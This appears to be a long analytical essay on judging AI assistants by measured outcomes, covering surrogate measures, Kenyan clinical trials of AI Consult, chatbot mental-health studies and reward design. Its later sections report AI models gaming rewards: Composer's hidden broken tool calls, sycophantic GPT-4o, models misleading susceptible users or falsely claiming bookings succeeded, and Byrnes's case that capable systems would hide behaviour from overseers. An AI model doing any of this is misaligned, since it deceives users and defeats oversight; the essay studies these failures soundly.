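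*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The first is that no unrecorded confounder affects who gets the assistant, which random assignment ensures. The second is Prentice's condition, applied to all the early measures together. The assistant's bad advice about chest pain would still violate it, because neither blood pressure nor pill-taking would reveal the harm. The third, called comparability, is that people with the same early measures have the same later outcomes in the old records as in the trial. If hospitals have become better at preventing strokes since those records began, all four percentages will be too high.

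The old records can also mislead because people who take their pills reliably may smoke less, which would explain part of the gap between 8% and 2%. An assistant that gets people to take their pills doesn't make them stop smoking, so the index would overstate its benefit. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation* warns of overestimates for this reason, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* proposes a version of the method for cases where influences like smoking weren't recorded.

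The method has worked well in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used it to estimate how a treatment would affect revenue from customers over 18 months. After the first month, the estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those later calculated from actual revenue. Choosing whom to target by adding up revenue from the first one to six months did no detectably better than the company's existing practice. Many companies, however, use a cruder method than an index. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which reports on industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", where analysts treat the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as the long-run effect on the same measure.

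Revenue is an easy case for estimating long-term outcomes from early measures, because early and late revenue are the same kind of thing and a company can check its estimate after 18 months. A hospital might have to wait five years to check an estimate of health effects, and by then it would probably have replaced the AI assistant.

### One tool, followed from notes to patients

Most evidence about medical language models comes from early measures such as diagnostic accuracy, not from effects on patients' health. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to work through written cases with or without access to a language model. Students with access got the main diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. This is a very large effect on decisions, but the study involved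 no patients, so it could not measure effects on health.

Researchers have followed one tool, Penda Health's AI Consult, much further. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes at Penda's 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by an internship.

The first version of the tool was available on request. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The reviewing doctors found that the tool's management advice followed local guidelines 99% of the time, but that in 115 visits (7.8%) it had recommended something actively harmful. In 67 of those visits, the harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, the final notes no longer contained a risk that had been in the clinician's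 first draft. These counts don't show whether patients were better off overall, since one dangerous prescription could outweigh many small corrections.

Penda's own earlier audit of 100 cases had found no harmful advice. If 7.8% of the answers had been harmful by the audit's standard, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000. The auditors were probably more lenient, or the cases were different. The result therefore depends a good deal on who rates the answers, even at the first link.

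The second version checks the notes automatically during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports a study of nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper.

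Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested almost the same tool in a trial designed around patient outcomes (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which clinicians had used the tool, decided which cases counted as failures.

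The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and the non-profit PATH sponsored it. Agweyu and colleagues disclose that OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the study, and that two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

The table combines results from both studies. The percentages for treatment errors are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues give.

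| Link | Measure | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Visits with a treatment error, 2025 study | 49% | 57% |
| Treatment | Feverish patients given antibiotics only when appropriate, 2026 trial | 42% | 46% |
| Symptoms | Patients not feeling better after eight days, 2025 study | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Symptoms | Treatment failure within 14 days, 2026 trial | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Survival | Hospital stay or death within 14 days, 2026 trial | 0.3% | 0.4% |

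Only the first row shows a difference too large for chance to explain easily. The raters found treatment errors in more than half of ordinary visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered the phone said they felt better a week later. Many illnesses seen at a clinic get better anyway, so most of these errors can't have made much difference within a week. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, and the raters saw only the notes, so some of the improvement in the first row may be in the notes rather than the care.

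### Reading the null result

The treatment failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with an interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The estimate and the raw rates point in opposite directions because the trial randomised staff instead of patients, which left the two groups with different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without it, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. The analysis rightly adjusts for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, but with only 196 failures among 103 officers, the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model.

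The trial was also too small to detect a realistic benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. If the tool reduced failures by 13%, the same proportion as treatment errors in the earlier study, the rate would fall from 2% to 1.74%. Detecting that change would take about 128,000 patients, allowing for similarities in results among patients of the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest effects on hospital stays and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

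The results rule out a large benefit within two weeks. The estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial also confirmed that the tool improved what clinicians wrote. Those who had it were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. They also spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. Running the model cost 4 cents per patient, excluding other costs such as maintaining the software.

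A 14-day average can miss real benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her notice an infant's heart murmur, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect. The child started medication and may need surgery. In a case like this, the tool might prevent a death months or years later, which a two-week trial wouldn't record. But this is a single case, and it has to be weighed against any in which the tool misled someone.

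The earlier study also shows that a user's reaction can be a poor surrogate for good care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients went elsewhere for further care after visits where the raters thought the clinician had prescribed an unsuitable medicine, compared with 12.3% after visits where all the medicines were appropriate. The researchers suggest that patients leave satisfied when they get the medicine they wanted, whether or not they needed it. A clinic that judged its assistant by how few patients went elsewhere would have been rewarding unsuitable prescriptions.

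### Symptoms and loneliness

Trials for depression and anxiety can measure symptoms more easily because researchers can just ask participants about them. Heinz and colleagues tested a generative AI therapy chatbot in a month-long trial, summarised in *The Digital Mirror*, with 210 participants who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* that participants who used the chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list.

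A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they aren't getting help yet, and people with the chatbot know they are, which can affect how both groups describe their mood. The benefit might also come more from having something to talk to every day than from any therapy the chatbot provides. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used a better design for separating these explanations, randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot.

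The wider evidence is mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combines ten studies of depression, with 1,301 participants, and finds that chatbots lowered symptom scores by 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.17 to 0.62). If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user ended up with milder symptoms than about 66% of the comparison group. Results varied a lot between studies. In eight studies of anxiety, the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations, and the interval included zero.

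A study that asks people directly about their loneliness still needs a comparison group and enough time. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. But loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because participants found the researchers' daily check-ins caring. On most days, chatbot users were less lonely after their sessions than the control group, so the chatbot seems to have had some immediate effect.

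*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) ran for three weeks and had the control group play word games. Both groups spent at least ten minutes on their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The researchers found no significant difference in loneliness or in participants' relationships, although chatbot users reported a stronger wish to connect with other people after one and two weeks. The studies used different chatbots and comparisons, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a better mood after a chat is an unreliable surrogate for lower loneliness weeks later.

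An assistant could also relieve someone's loneliness in the evening while making them depend on it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a randomised study designed to detect this by measuring emotional dependence and problematic use as well as loneliness.

### How little there is

Few trials of language models have measured patients' health. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre calls the Kenyan trial, which its researchers worked on, one of the first in the world to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review of AI tools more generally, found 11 studies, only five of which reported any patient outcomes.

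Other recent studies measure earlier outcomes instead of health effects. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang, 2026) reports a four-week pilot trial with 45 dialysis patients in South Korea. Patients whose chatbot had their own clinical data reported fewer unmet needs for information about medicines and diet than patients with a general chatbot. The comparison with ordinary care was inconclusive, and it is not yet known whether better-informed patients stay healthier.

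At a Boston hospital, 98 patients described their symptoms to Google's medical chatbot AMIE before seeing a doctor. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the supervising clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. The true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that the study had no comparison group and that Google's parent company paid for it.

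### Trials that outlast their models

PATH (2025) announced the Kenyan trial in March 2025. The researchers finished enrolling patients in July, and a journal received their paper in December. The paper appeared in June 2026, 15 months after the announcement, although the outcome it reported took only 14 days.

By then GPT-4o was out of date. OpenAI says its later model o3 scored twice as high on HealthBench, the company's test of answers to medical questions. Korom and colleagues were already using o3 to help rate clinicians' notes in July 2025, the month the trial of GPT-4o stopped enrolling. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their result is a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better. Hwang's trial, published in November 2026, also used GPT-4o. In a five-year trial with strokes as its outcome, the model would be even more out of date by the end.

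Such trials are still useful, because much of what they find doesn't depend on which model was tested. About 20 in every 1,000 patients without AI Consult had a treatment failure, so even a perfect assistant couldn't have prevented more than about 20 per 1,000. The same limit would apply to a newer model in the same clinics.

Clinicians may also respond to a better model's advice much as they did to earlier advice. In the 2026 trial, experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. More accurate alerts might earn more trust, but better advice can't help a patient if the clinician ignores it. In the 2025 study, the reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% in the main period, with the same underlying model. Between the two periods, Penda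 made the tool faster and started coaching clinicians to act on its alerts. The intervals for the two figures overlap, so the gain is uncertain, but it suggests that a clinic might get as much from training its clinicians better as from a better model.

Safety findings carry over least from one model to the next. The experts judged 4.2% of the red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and a successor could make fewer such mistakes or entirely new ones. A surrogate may also stop predicting health outcomes when the model changes. Even if a long trial showed that fewer treatment errors led to fewer deaths, researchers could use errors to evaluate the next model only if it affected patients in the same ways, which a model that also started chatting to patients at home would not. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* makes a related complaint that doctors extended CAST's findings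 from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence.

A sensible compromise is to repeat the quick measurements for every new model and run the slow ones on the service as a whole. A health system could randomly assign clinicians to work with or without an assistant, keep the groups the same through several updates, and record which version each patient's clinician used. After three years it would know much less about any single version than about the average effect of having an up-to-date assistant, but that average is closer to what it is buying than the effect of one old model.

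Penda's software can run in what Korom and colleagues call shadow mode, where the model checks a clinician's notes without displaying its advice. This could help with the quick measurements. Staff filed five safety reports involving clinicians without the tool, and in three of them the hidden advice might have prevented the error if someone had seen and followed it. One of these involved the death of a young adult with chest pain. A clinic could run a new model in shadow mode for a week to see which dangers it catches that the old one missed, but this wouldn't show whether clinicians would have followed its advice.

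### Consent and joining the records

All these studies need data on both what the system advised and what happened to the patient. In Kenya, matching patients to their records was fairly easy because the assistant was built into the medical record. Agweyu and colleagues failed to match only 13 of more than 10,000 patients. Learning how patients fared afterwards took more work. In the 2025 study, Penda relied on its routine follow-up calls, and about 60% of patients had no recorded outcome. In the 2026 trial, research assistants kept calling people they couldn't reach at first, and lost track of fewer than 1%.

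The studies also handled consent differently. For the trial, research assistants explained the study to patients before the consultation, told them AI would assist the clinician, and asked for written consent. Only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined. The 2025 study relied on Penda's general consent form, which covers follow-up calls and research on records without names. Patients had agreed to it in 78% of eligible visits. The ethics committee accepted this because the study used only routine data and didn't change patients' care beyond what the clinics were already introducing. That is reasonable for a tool that checks a clinician's work, but it gave patients no specific chance to object to the AI.

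When people use a chatbot at home, the company holds the conversations, while their health outcomes are in hospital or insurer records. To link these records, researchers need an identifier that appears in both, but privacy rules usually require them to remove it. One solution is for an independent body to hold the names and give each person a random code. The company and the hospital or insurer then send their data under that code, so researchers can link the records without seeing names.

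Removing names may not keep people anonymous, because they describe themselves in conversation. Penda trains its clinicians to keep identifying details out of their notes, but its staff still found possible ones in about 5 of every 10,000 notes. Members of the public have no such training, and someone who tells a chatbot about a rare illness, her job and her town may be recognisable without her name. The patients who tried AMIE also worried about confidentiality. If the most worried people refuse to have their records linked, the results will describe only the people who trust the chatbot.

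A patient who agrees to a study of whether an assistant works hasn't necessarily agreed to let a company train a model on the linked data, with her blood pressure as a reward. Training also makes it harder to withdraw. Penda's patients could ask for their data to be removed until 15 days after the 2025 study ended, after which the anonymised records could no longer be traced to them. If a developer had already trained a model on those records, deleting them wouldn't undo the changes to the model's weights.

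## What happens when a measured outcome is maximised

A developer might expect measured outcomes to be safer to maximise than people's approval. For example, a patient may rate a health assistant highly because it agrees with her, but agreeing with her won't change her blood pressure reading. The developer might therefore see an advantage in training the assistant on patients' blood pressure rather than their opinions.

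The shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues give this argument some support, because assistants stopped gaining from false claims about a television once the judge knew whether it met the customer's requirement. But the argument depends on three assumptions: that the record shows what happened, that the recorded quantity is what people want, and that nobody suffers an unrecorded loss. Training makes any behaviour that raises the recorded quantity more likely, including behaviour that makes one of these assumptions false.

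### Keeping failures out of the record

Cursor's coding model, Composer, calls tools to read files or run commands. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid penalties without falsifying anything.

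Suppose Composer gets 100 easy tasks, of which it completes 90%, and 100 hard ones, of which it completes 20%. If a success earns 1 and a failure −1, the average reward is 0.8 on the easy tasks, −0.6 on the hard ones and 0.1 overall. Each penalty makes Composer less likely to attempt a hard task properly and more likely to do something else, including making a broken tool call. If every hard task ends in a broken call and Cursor discards them all, the average reward rises to 0.8, although users get no help with the hard tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

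Composer also learned to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request instead. Cursor wanted it to ask some questions, since requests are often ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking more never became a disadvantage. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses containing an edit was falling, and changed the reward. Without that change, the share would have fallen steeply.

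Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, because every step from collecting data to calculating the reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats scores higher, whereas real users want their work done and will object, so each trick reveals a mistake that developers can fix.

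This works for tricks that annoy people and leave a trace in the data. It did not protect against the broken calls, because Cursor was discarding the examples in which users might have shown their annoyance. Cursor discovered the needless questions through a statistic it tracked separately from the reward. Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model by definition if "our reward truly captures what users want", but in both cases the reward did not capture this.

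### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

Developers can't rely on users to expose a model's way of gaming a measure if the users enjoy it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI didn't report how much each change contributed to the flattery, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown.

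The release of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o is evidence that flattery can be hard to detect in aggregate numbers. Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release check specifically for flattery, and it chose to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

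OpenAI's A/B tests also track how people use a model, and this behavioural data didn't stop the release either. People may well spend more time with an assistant that flatters them. This weakens one possible defence of measured outcomes, which is that a thumbs-up is an opinion and the episode only confirms that flattery can sway opinions.

Time spent is close to what Meta set out to increase in the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the underlying model. The aim was engagement, which Meta measured in two ways during week-long A/B tests:

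breadth = share of time periods in which a user engaged, averaged over all users

depth = total engagement / number of users who engaged at all

The best results were an 8.8% rise in breadth and a 19.4% rise in depth. Both measure what people do, which can differ from what they want. Suppose 50 people chat for 10 minutes a week and another 50 for 30 minutes, so depth is 20 minutes. If the first 50 leave because the characters have become tiresome, depth rises to 30 minutes even though total use has fallen by a quarter. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to measure both. But neither measure can show whether a lonely person who chats for three hours a night is better off for it.

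Meta also trained models to predict individual reactions, such as whether a user would send another message within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. A user may send another message because she is enjoying herself or because the character misunderstood her. Nie and colleagues found these reactions noisy even after heavy filtering, and relied mainly on preference labels from trained annotators. Of the predicted reactions, they ended up using only another message and a thumbs-up, to help select training examples.

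Meta had to check even the annotators' preferences against live use. On conversations from the public, its reward model gave version 12 a 70.7% win rate over its predecessor, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal conversations, the win rate was only 43.7%. When Meta tested version 12 on users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. These measured outcomes showed that the policy had overfitted to the reward model. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

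Engagement was less useful for catching a change in style. The characters' use of emojis rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, to a level that Nie and colleagues considered templated and inauthentic. But version 11 also raised engagement depth by 18.2%, so if Meta had judged it by engagement alone, it would have had no reason to worry about the emojis.

### Misleading the users who are easiest to mislead

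Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far a model might go to please users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model learned a harmful way to raise its ratings in each of the four kinds of conversation they tested.

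| What the user wants | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Support with a temptation, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user to give in |
| A booking, when the booking tool returns an error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| An answer to a political question | Agree with the user's views, however extreme |

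The model had been through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start, but these habits appeared within a few rounds. In that experiment every user rewarded the habits, which isn't realistic for people asking for help with a drug problem. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the temptation experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise and mislead them while giving the others proper advice.

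A minority this small is enough because a policy can respond differently to different prompts. Encouraging a susceptible user earns a thumbs-up and doesn't lower the model's ratings from anyone else. This behaviour is also hard to detect. A developer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The manipulative models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

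The susceptible users in the experiment may have been easier to identify than they would be in real life. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The clues in a real conversation may be subtler, though someone who talks to a chatbot every day gives it many of them.

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples throughout training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using other language models to filter bad conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but after this filtering the trained model sometimes manipulated users in subtler ways.

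Rewarding a more objective outcome would have helped in the booking conversations. The airline's records show whether the user has a ticket, and a model rewarded for real tickets would gain nothing by inventing one. The conversations about harmful actions are more troubling for the argument that flattery can't change facts. In those, a simulated user who tried the harmful action enjoyed it and then gave the chatbot better ratings. The ratings truthfully reflected a good experience, and the chatbot increased them by steering users into it. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic. But a real person who took up smoking might also enjoy the first month, and a developer who measured her satisfaction after that month would be rewarding the advice that started her smoking.

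### Gains for one side

Higher sales can be accurately recorded and be what the seller wants, yet still come at someone else's expense. Suppose honest advertising sells 500 phone cases at a profit of $5 each, and falsely calling them silicone sells 560. The false claim earns the seller an extra $300. If each of the 560 buyers would have paid $2 less had they known the material, they lose $1,120 in total. A model trained on the seller's profit is rewarded for the extra $300 but not penalised for the buyers' loss.

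In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for this effect in sales, elections and social media. They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, write pitches for electronic goods on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the message that the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Throughout, El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

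The table shows the results of text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience chose the trained model's message over the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation, and its results matched human checks on 88 of 100 examples.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False messages before | False messages after |
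|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

One trained model made up a claim about a silicone watch case. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" in the article to 80.

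The paper's summary makes the results sound more alarming than its table does. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the 6.3% is a margin above an even split between competitors, not extra sales. The 14.0% is the relative rise from 2.3% to 2.6% in the table's first row. On a test set of 1,024 products, that is about three more deceptive pitches, which could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. Llama's fell from about 80 to 57.

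The case for a general effect therefore rests on how often the changes went in the same direction. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, defined by age, income and similar facts instead of by life stories. Deceptive pitches and populist campaign language became more common in all eight combinations of model, method and audience. Disinformation was less consistent, since in elections it rose by about a quarter with the original audience but didn't change on average with the new one. Populism is also a debatable sign of harm because, as El and Zou acknowledge, it can express what people really feel.

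No one in the main experiments bought anything or voted. The audience chose between messages before there were any consequences, so in that respect its choices were more like preference labels than sales figures. El and Zou did ask real people to compare one trained model's pitches with those of its untrained version, and people chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This confirms that the pitches became more appealing to people, but the comparison didn't test whether deception would still work once customers could return goods and post angry reviews. El and Zou suggest that real customers, who can check claims elsewhere, might penalise it.

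Returns and reviews could make the seller bear some of the buyers' losses. They offer less protection to people who never deal with the seller, such as someone who hears a false death toll from a friend and believes it. In those cases, somebody else has to restrain the seller. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on their election task, OpenAI's service rejected the job because of its subject. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

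### Byrnes's objection to Silver and Sutton

Developers found and corrected the problems at Cursor, OpenAI and Meta. Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning systems, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that fixing problems as they are found will stop working if AI systems become as capable as Silver and Sutton hope.

He starts from their own example, an assistant that a user asks to improve her fitness. Its reward combines her heart rate, sleep and steps. A capable enough system could raise the step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker or by forcing her to exercise. It could raise recorded sleep by drugging her. If it were rewarded for her Spanish exam results in five years, it could bribe the examiner, or acquire money and computers in case they turn out to be useful.

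Silver and Sutton propose letting the user's feedback adjust how the reward combines these measurements. Silver has said that a system whose overall goal is human well-being would notice people's distress and change course before it did great damage. Byrnes replies that choosing among combinations of measurements doesn't help if every available combination leads to dangerous behaviour when a system maximises it. He adds that feedback is itself a measurement that a powerful system could control, by pressuring the user to say she is happy.

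He agrees that the current approach of training a system, seeing what goes wrong and changing the reward will keep working for a while. He thinks it will fail once a system can plan well enough to treat its developers' corrections as an obstacle. Such a system would hide its behaviour until the developers could no longer stop it.

The argument's weak point is the claim that every combination is dangerous. Byrnes supports it with examples and an offer to find the flaw in any reward someone proposes, which is a reasonable challenge but not a proof. The danger also depends on what the system can do. A fitness app that can only send messages can't force its users to exercise, though it could still frighten or mislead them. The argument concerns systems that learn nearly everything from reward, as Silver and Sutton propose. Byrnes says it doesn't describe today's language models, which get most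 of their behaviour from imitating human text.

Within that scope, he identifies a gap in their plan. A user's feedback can correct the reward only while she can see what the system is doing and is free to object. Composer's broken tool calls stayed hidden because of how Cursor filtered its data, and Composer did not plan to hide them.

### Rewarding steps instead of results

If results are dangerous to maximise, developers could instead reward a system for taking sensible steps. The research organisation Ought makes the case for this in *The spectrum* (2022), pointing out that people trust many things before seeing any results. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, not because they had launched a hundred similar telescopes.

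For example, a developer could train an AI business adviser on later profits, so that it learns to make whatever decisions turn out to be profitable. Or the developer could train it to make decisions that a well-informed person, using AI tools to examine them, judges to be sound before the results are known. The second adviser gains nothing from manipulating the accounts, because its reward doesn't depend on them. It can also learn about questions whose results come too late to train on, such as the effects of a policy over 30 years.

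Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn a similar idea into a training method. The name is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for everything that follows from it. Under MONA, later rewards don't count:

ordinary credit for a step = its own reward + all later rewards

MONA credit for a step = its own reward + a reviewer's approval of that step

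Suppose a coding model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes. The program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and weak tests every time. Ordinary training gives thorough tests an average credit of 0.6 and weak ones 1, so the model learns to write weak tests. Under MONA, the credit for writing tests doesn't depend on whether the program later passes. If a reviewer scores the thorough tests 0.9 and the weak ones 0.2, the model learns to write thorough tests.

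The reviewer can still think about the future when deciding what to approve, but the model isn't trained to find long plans that she doesn't understand. This is meant to prevent cheating that takes several steps. A model could still cheat within a single step, for example by writing tests that look thorough but aren't.

Byrnes finds MONA too limiting because a system that can't learn from distant results can't discover plans that people wouldn't have thought of. Such discoveries are the main attraction of Silver and Sutton's proposal. He regards the danger and the benefit as inseparable, since both come from effective plans that people don't understand. Developers also have a historical reason to resist the idea. Ought admits that in computer vision and language, systems trained as a whole on results did much better than systems built from understandable parts, and replaced them.

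The more basic problem is that a system trained on approved steps learns the approver's mistakes. For example, a reviewer who saw one of Composer's needless questions would probably have approved it, because asking before a risky edit seems careful. The problem became visible only when Cursor measured how rarely Composer was making edits.

Prescribing the heart drug flecainide to suppress extra heartbeats killed patients, although it looked like sound medicine at every step. Better supervision of individual prescriptions wouldn't have helped, because the supervisors also believed the treatment was sound. They and the doctors learned it was harmful from a trial that counted deaths.

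## Combining outcomes with human preferences

The trial of flecainide exposed a mistake that doctors and their supervisors shared, but counting deaths would never show that an assistant had been contemptuous or had lied. Developers therefore have good reason to use both measured outcomes and human preferences. They can add the two together, use one to set a limit on the other, use people's preferences to choose which outcomes count, or use a few known outcomes to correct many human judgements.

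### Adding rewards together

The simplest method multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emojis that people leave on messages from its chatbot, Meta AI. A heart records a user's action, but it is also partly a preference, because people leave one when they like a message, usually before acting on it. The hearts come from real users with their own questions rather than from paid labellers.

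Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. New users who marked a 10-percentage-point larger share of messages with a heart on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. For thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher. These correlations may not be causal, since people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

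Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. The researchers collected a million messages, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with different weights and compared them in an A/B test, using at least a million prompts per version.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
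| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% interval for the gain in hearts is about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive version. Hearts are so rare that a 28% gain means only 28 more per 100,000 messages. Safety scores also fell in both versions. The 16% fall in the helpfulness score is clearly a change for the worse, but its severity is hard to judge because the score comes from a Bradley–Terry model and has no natural zero.

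People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it wished him well and said "Bye!", and it replied to each of his next messages in much the same way. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

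Some invented numbers show how a weight can turn such a habit from a loss into a gain. Suppose a needless goodbye lowers an answer's helpfulness score by 0.2 and raises its heart score by 0.5. The total reward then changes by

0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.09 with the moderate weight

0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.01 with the aggressive weight

A weighted sum trades rewards off at a fixed rate, so a large enough gain on one can offset any loss on another. Nobody knows the right weights in advance. Han and colleagues tried different weights and judged that the moderate version balanced the rewards well. Their set-up gave even less protection than the example suggests, because each reward model scored answers only to its own set of prompts. Answers to the prompts used for hearts got no helpfulness score that could penalize a needless goodbye.

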